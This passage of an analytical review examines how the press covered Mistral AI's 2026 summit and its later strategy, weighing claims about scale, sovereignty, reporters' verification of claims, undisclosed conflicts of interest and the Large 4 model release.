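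Few of these accounts discussed the burden that control places on the customer. The research firm Gartner had raised this issue in March, when Mistral launched its system for training custom models. Gartner's *Mistral Forge Matters, but Complete Control Over Models Comes at a Cost* (2026) warned that a company with its own model also has to manage it over its lifetime, set rules for its use and find people with the right skills. A bank the size of BNP Paribas can probably do this, but a smaller company might prefer to rent a model and leave that work to the supplier.

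### Small compared with whom?

The accounts largely agreed that Mistral was much smaller than its American competitors. AFP's *French AI firm Mistral announces deals with BMW, Airbus* described Mistral as trying to "punch above its weight" against American and Chinese firms. Business Insider pointed out that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in the week of the summit, nearly five times Mistral's valuation at the time. VentureBeat considered Mistral too large to dismiss as a research laboratory but still dwarfed by its American rivals, and Patience wrote that the revenue gap was "not trivial".

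Bloomberg also mentioned OpenAI's revenue, but it compared Mistral's move into manufacturing with the work of the simulation start-up PhysicsX and of companies founded by Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li. LeCun and Li are working on "world models", which predict how people and objects move. Compared with these companies, Mistral's thousand employees and its contracts with Airbus and BMW look like strengths. The better comparison depends on what a customer is buying. A programmer choosing a coding agent will compare Mistral with Anthropic, but a carmaker that wants faster crash simulations has to consider PhysicsX too.

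The sharpest argument about scale was on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, where van Gilst had posted his notes as vnglst. Simon Willison called Mistral's focus on on-premises and European-hosted models very smart. One reply called it merely a fair choice for a company with few other options. Another commenter asked why a business would install Mistral's models instead of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family. Someone answered that Mistral offers salespeople and consultants from the company that built the model, and from within the EU. The questioner objected that this made Mistral sound like another consulting business, not a future giant.

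The objection matters for Mistral's valuation because a consultancy usually has to hire more people to earn more, and investors seldom value it like a software company. To avoid being valued like a consultancy, Mistral needs a growing share of its income to come from licences, tokens and computing, which it can sell without adding staff at the same rate. Mistral hasn't published how much of its income comes from these sources.

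### A supplier or a symbol

Business Insider opened by comparing the summit to "a campaign rally for Europe's AI ambitions" and described giant screens beside a catwalk-style stage. It concluded that large companies were rallying around Mistral because it stood for the belief that Europe can build and profit from the next major technology.

Other outlets also treated Mistral as a test for Europe. Euronews's *Airbus and BMW strike deals with France’s Mistral* (Hajdari, 2026) presented the contracts as part of a search for alternatives to American technology companies. In June, Atlantico wrote in *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) that Mistral alone embodied both the hopes and the limits of European digital sovereignty. It called the French government's newly announced €655 million for AI derisory next to the hundreds of billions spent in the United States.

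Attendees often judged the summit in the same way. Martin Zeps, the Latvian telecoms executive, praised the turnout, as did an attendee on Hacker News who saw leaders of Europe's major listed companies there. James Shannon, a sales director at the software company GrowthBook, found the growth in customers striking and called the day "a really good PR moment". Although a full hall is a success for a political movement, for a supplier it shows that potential customers are curious, which is useful but far from proof that the products work.

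Some French writers were wary of Mistral's political role. FrenchWeb wrote in October that Macron had given Mistral a role too big for such a young company, and that critics had been quick to point out the gap between the political rhetoric and reality. An undated article on the developer site Developpez.com, *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, described Mistral as a former rival of OpenAI that had lost ground because it lacked computing power and money, and had become a specialist in European sovereignty.

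ActuIA stressed that sovereignty is also a practical matter for customers. It found real demand among public bodies, banks and manufacturers, but noted that Mistral still depends on Nvidia's chips. Mensch told WIRED that running open-weight models on domestic infrastructure is one of the few ways European businesses can guarantee that nobody interrupts their access to AI. The suspension of two Anthropic models in June, shortly after the summit, made his argument much easier to believe.

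### What reporters checked

The summit produced many articles but much less independent reporting. Quartz compiled its account from France 24, Euronews and Bloomberg. From France 24 it took a quotation in which Mensch says the most important uses of AI lie in research and the creation of physical objects. The same quotation appears word for word in AFP's story. France 24 may well have got it from AFP, whose reports newspapers and broadcasters around the world republish, in which case the quotation in all three outlets came from one reporter.

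VentureBeat gave the fullest account of the keynote, but several mistakes suggest that it worked from a recording or an automatic transcript. It called the reasoning model "Magistrale" instead of Magistral and a document-reading model "Mr. Lossier", probably a mishearing of Mistral's OCR model. These errors don't change the article's argument, but they show that nobody checked the names against Mistral's product list. The article also repeated the two strongest performance claims, ASML's "120 times faster" and BNP Paribas's figures, from customer videos that Mistral showed on stage. It attributed both properly but didn't say how either customer had measured them.

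Mistral's revenue target, headcount and data centre plans also came from the company. Reporters could attribute them to Mistral but had no public accounts to check them against. Even the size of the audience is uncertain. Mistral had advertised more than 1,400 people, while AFP reported "hundreds of guests".

Some outlets added evidence of their own. ActuIA looked for contract amounts and reported that most were missing. Business Insider found Soltani by speaking to people in the audience as well as on the stage. Heise tested Vibe the day after its launch.

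On 28 May, the customers mainly explained their plans. Faury gave a franker answer about Airbus only in June, when someone asked him directly for results.

### Who had an interest in Mistral's success

AFP has done business with Mistral. Under a January 2025 agreement, Le Chat was to use AFP's text in six languages to answer questions about the news, according to a Fortune article that drew on AFP's interview with Mensch. AFP could therefore benefit if Mistral succeeded. There is little sign that this softened its reporting, since its summit story stressed Mistral's small size and its later interview pressed Mensch on military AI and the risk of losing control.

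Futurum sells research and advice to technology companies. It discloses that it works or has worked with many of them, "including those mentioned in this article", and that Patience holds no shares in any. The note mentions Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and the three large American cloud providers, among others. Readers can't tell which of these are clients, so Futurum's commercial interest might favour Mistral, its rivals or both.

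Two other disclosures were more specific. WIRED quoted Nicolas Granatino, the founder of a start-up accelerator, in support of open-source AI and mentioned that he owns a stake in Mistral. In the column that Le Monde Informatique published in June, Matt Asay admitted that he hadn't thought about Mistral for at least a year, until the man who once hired him at Amazon became its marketing chief. That connection is a reason to discount his enthusiasm a little, and his earlier inattention suggests that Mistral seldom came up among American software specialists.

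Business Insider was less thorough. It quoted Rodolphe Saadé of CMA CGM, a shipping group it described as a partner, and Holive on the benefits of running Mistral's models at BNP Paribas, but didn't mention that both companies own shares in Mistral. It also interviewed Accenture's technology lead for Europe, the Middle East and Africa about the demand for data sovereignty without saying that Accenture is both a partner and a customer of Mistral. These people know Mistral's products better than most of the audience did, but Business Insider should have disclosed their companies' ties to Mistral, which may have given them a reason to praise it.

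Many of the speakers also had commercial ties to Mistral. The company's speaker list includes Olivier Sichel of Caisse des Dépôts, a customer, and a manager from Nvidia, a supplier and shareholder. This is normal for a company conference, but a journalist who wanted an independent opinion had to look for one in the audience, where many people worked for sponsors or hoped to sell something to Mistral or its customers.

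### How the verdicts changed from August

In the summer, reporters began to ask who would pay for the strategy and who would bear the risk. The Next Web's coverage in May had led with the names of Mistral's industrial customers. Stanciuc's August article there examined Mistral's advance sales of computing and pointed out that ASML was both an investor and a buyer, which made its order weaker evidence of demand. One version of the headline overstated those sales by claiming that Mistral had pre-sold 1 GW, which is the capacity Mistral wants to have by 2030, not the amount the five buyers had ordered.

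In the same month, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, introduced Mensch as someone who wants a "global contender". That ambition is in some tension with the magazine's description of Mistral as a possible answer to a European problem. If customers buy from Mistral mainly because it is European, it will be harder to sell where that doesn't matter.

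In July, the French site 24matins' *Mistral AI accélère sur l’IA d’entreprise et la souveraineté européenne* (2026) argued that the usual description of Mistral as the French answer to OpenAI misses its main business, which is installing AI tools in large companies and public bodies. After the Samsung-led funding round in September, 24matins' *Face aux géants américains, Mistral AI abat la carte européenne* (2026) wrote that sovereign AI had gone from a conference slogan to a commercial argument. It also noted that Mistral now stressed its research, apparently in reply to people who thought that hosting Chinese models would reduce it to selling computing power.

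FW.MEDIA examined the finances most closely. It warned that controlling more layers would bring Mistral a larger market but also more costs, competitors and dependencies. It also noted that Mistral hadn't said whether existing shareholders sold some of their own shares in the round, in which case the company received less than the full €3 billion. Coverage celebrating the round as a European record had mostly left this out.

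A month later, after the preview of Large 4, FrenchWeb was more positive, writing that Mistral's execution deserved praise and that the repositioning was taking shape. It accepted that Large 4 didn't match the best American models, but thought the progress was enough to keep Mistral competitive. It also argued that a company that trains its own models on its own machines learns what its computing customers need, an advantage of the full stack that most coverage in May had missed.

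Some reporting on Large 4 stayed close to Mistral's language. Deutscher (2026) called the model "open-source" in *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap*, published on the day of the preview. The weights could not be downloaded until more than three weeks later, and the final licence restricts companies that want to sell access to the model. Her colleague Dotson (2026) used the more accurate "open weights" in *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*, but the headline also repeated Mistral's selling point of "sovereign control". Fortune's headline of 29 October was more careful, attributing the claim of "frontier" performance to Mistral and limiting it to open models. Independent tests available by then showed that Large 4 trailed several Chinese models overall.

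Coverage returned to the political framing in December. Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026) reported that Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other groups had pledged to speed up AI development in Europe, with projects that could generate up to €150 billion a year. That is more than 170 times the recurring revenue Mistral hoped to reach that month. Like the May announcements, the pledge is a statement of intent by large companies, and the €150 billion figure is an upper limit on what might follow.

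### Which doubts and hopes held up

Patience ended his May note with five developments to watch. Six months later, most of them were still open:

| What to watch, according to Patience | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Measurable results at Airbus, BMW and ASML | ASML reported finding some errors over 70 per cent faster; Airbus had no productivity gains in June; BMW had published no results |
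| Use of Vibe in large companies | Mistral reported millions of sessions a week, but no number of users |
| Les Ulis opening by the end of September | Unconfirmed |
| A funded programme to design chips | No sign of one; Lacroix said in June that it was too early |
| Sovereign services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Competition growing |

The last item was Patience's best prediction. On 30 November Futurum published his note on a sovereign AI summit that Google had held in Brussels. Microsoft was also offering Mistral's models on customers' own hardware with no outside connection. European control of data was a strong selling point for Mistral in May, but by the end of the year Mistral had to share much of that advantage with the companies it was meant to replace.

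The doubts about Mistral's models were partly justified. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the widely used database Redis and posts on Hacker News as antirez, wrote after the summit that he had cheered for Mistral but that almost any Chinese lab was doing better. Large 4 narrowed that gap and led on some coding tests, but the best Chinese models remained ahead overall. Van Gilst's disappointment was fair on the day, although Lample had promised the larger model from the stage and it did arrive, but late.

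A harsher commenter in the same discussion wrongly predicted that Mistral would give up on competitive models and talk about sovereignty instead. Another compared it with Aleph Alpha, a German start-up that had turned from building large language models to helping organisations use AI. Mistral does talk a great deal about sovereignty, but it also trained a trillion-parameter model and said it would put most of its new money into research. Before Large 4, WIRED described Mistral as shifting towards smaller, bespoke models, but that description now covers only part of what the company does.

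Van Gilst thought the strategy would succeed only if more European companies committed to it. Five organisations did so in August by agreeing to buy computing in advance. ActuIA set a stricter test of recurring revenue and measurable deployments. Mistral expected its recurring revenue to reach $1 billion by December, but few of its customers had published figures that outsiders could check.

VentureBeat's worry that Mistral would take on too much is the hardest to settle. The company kept all its layers and added a model for crash simulation and a service that hosts other developers' models. It missed its promised summer release of Large 4, and programmers were still waiting in late November for the Slack feature it had announced for June. Such delays are common at software companies, and neither has done Mistral much harm so far. A late data centre would do much more harm, because customers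 have already committed to paying for the computing.
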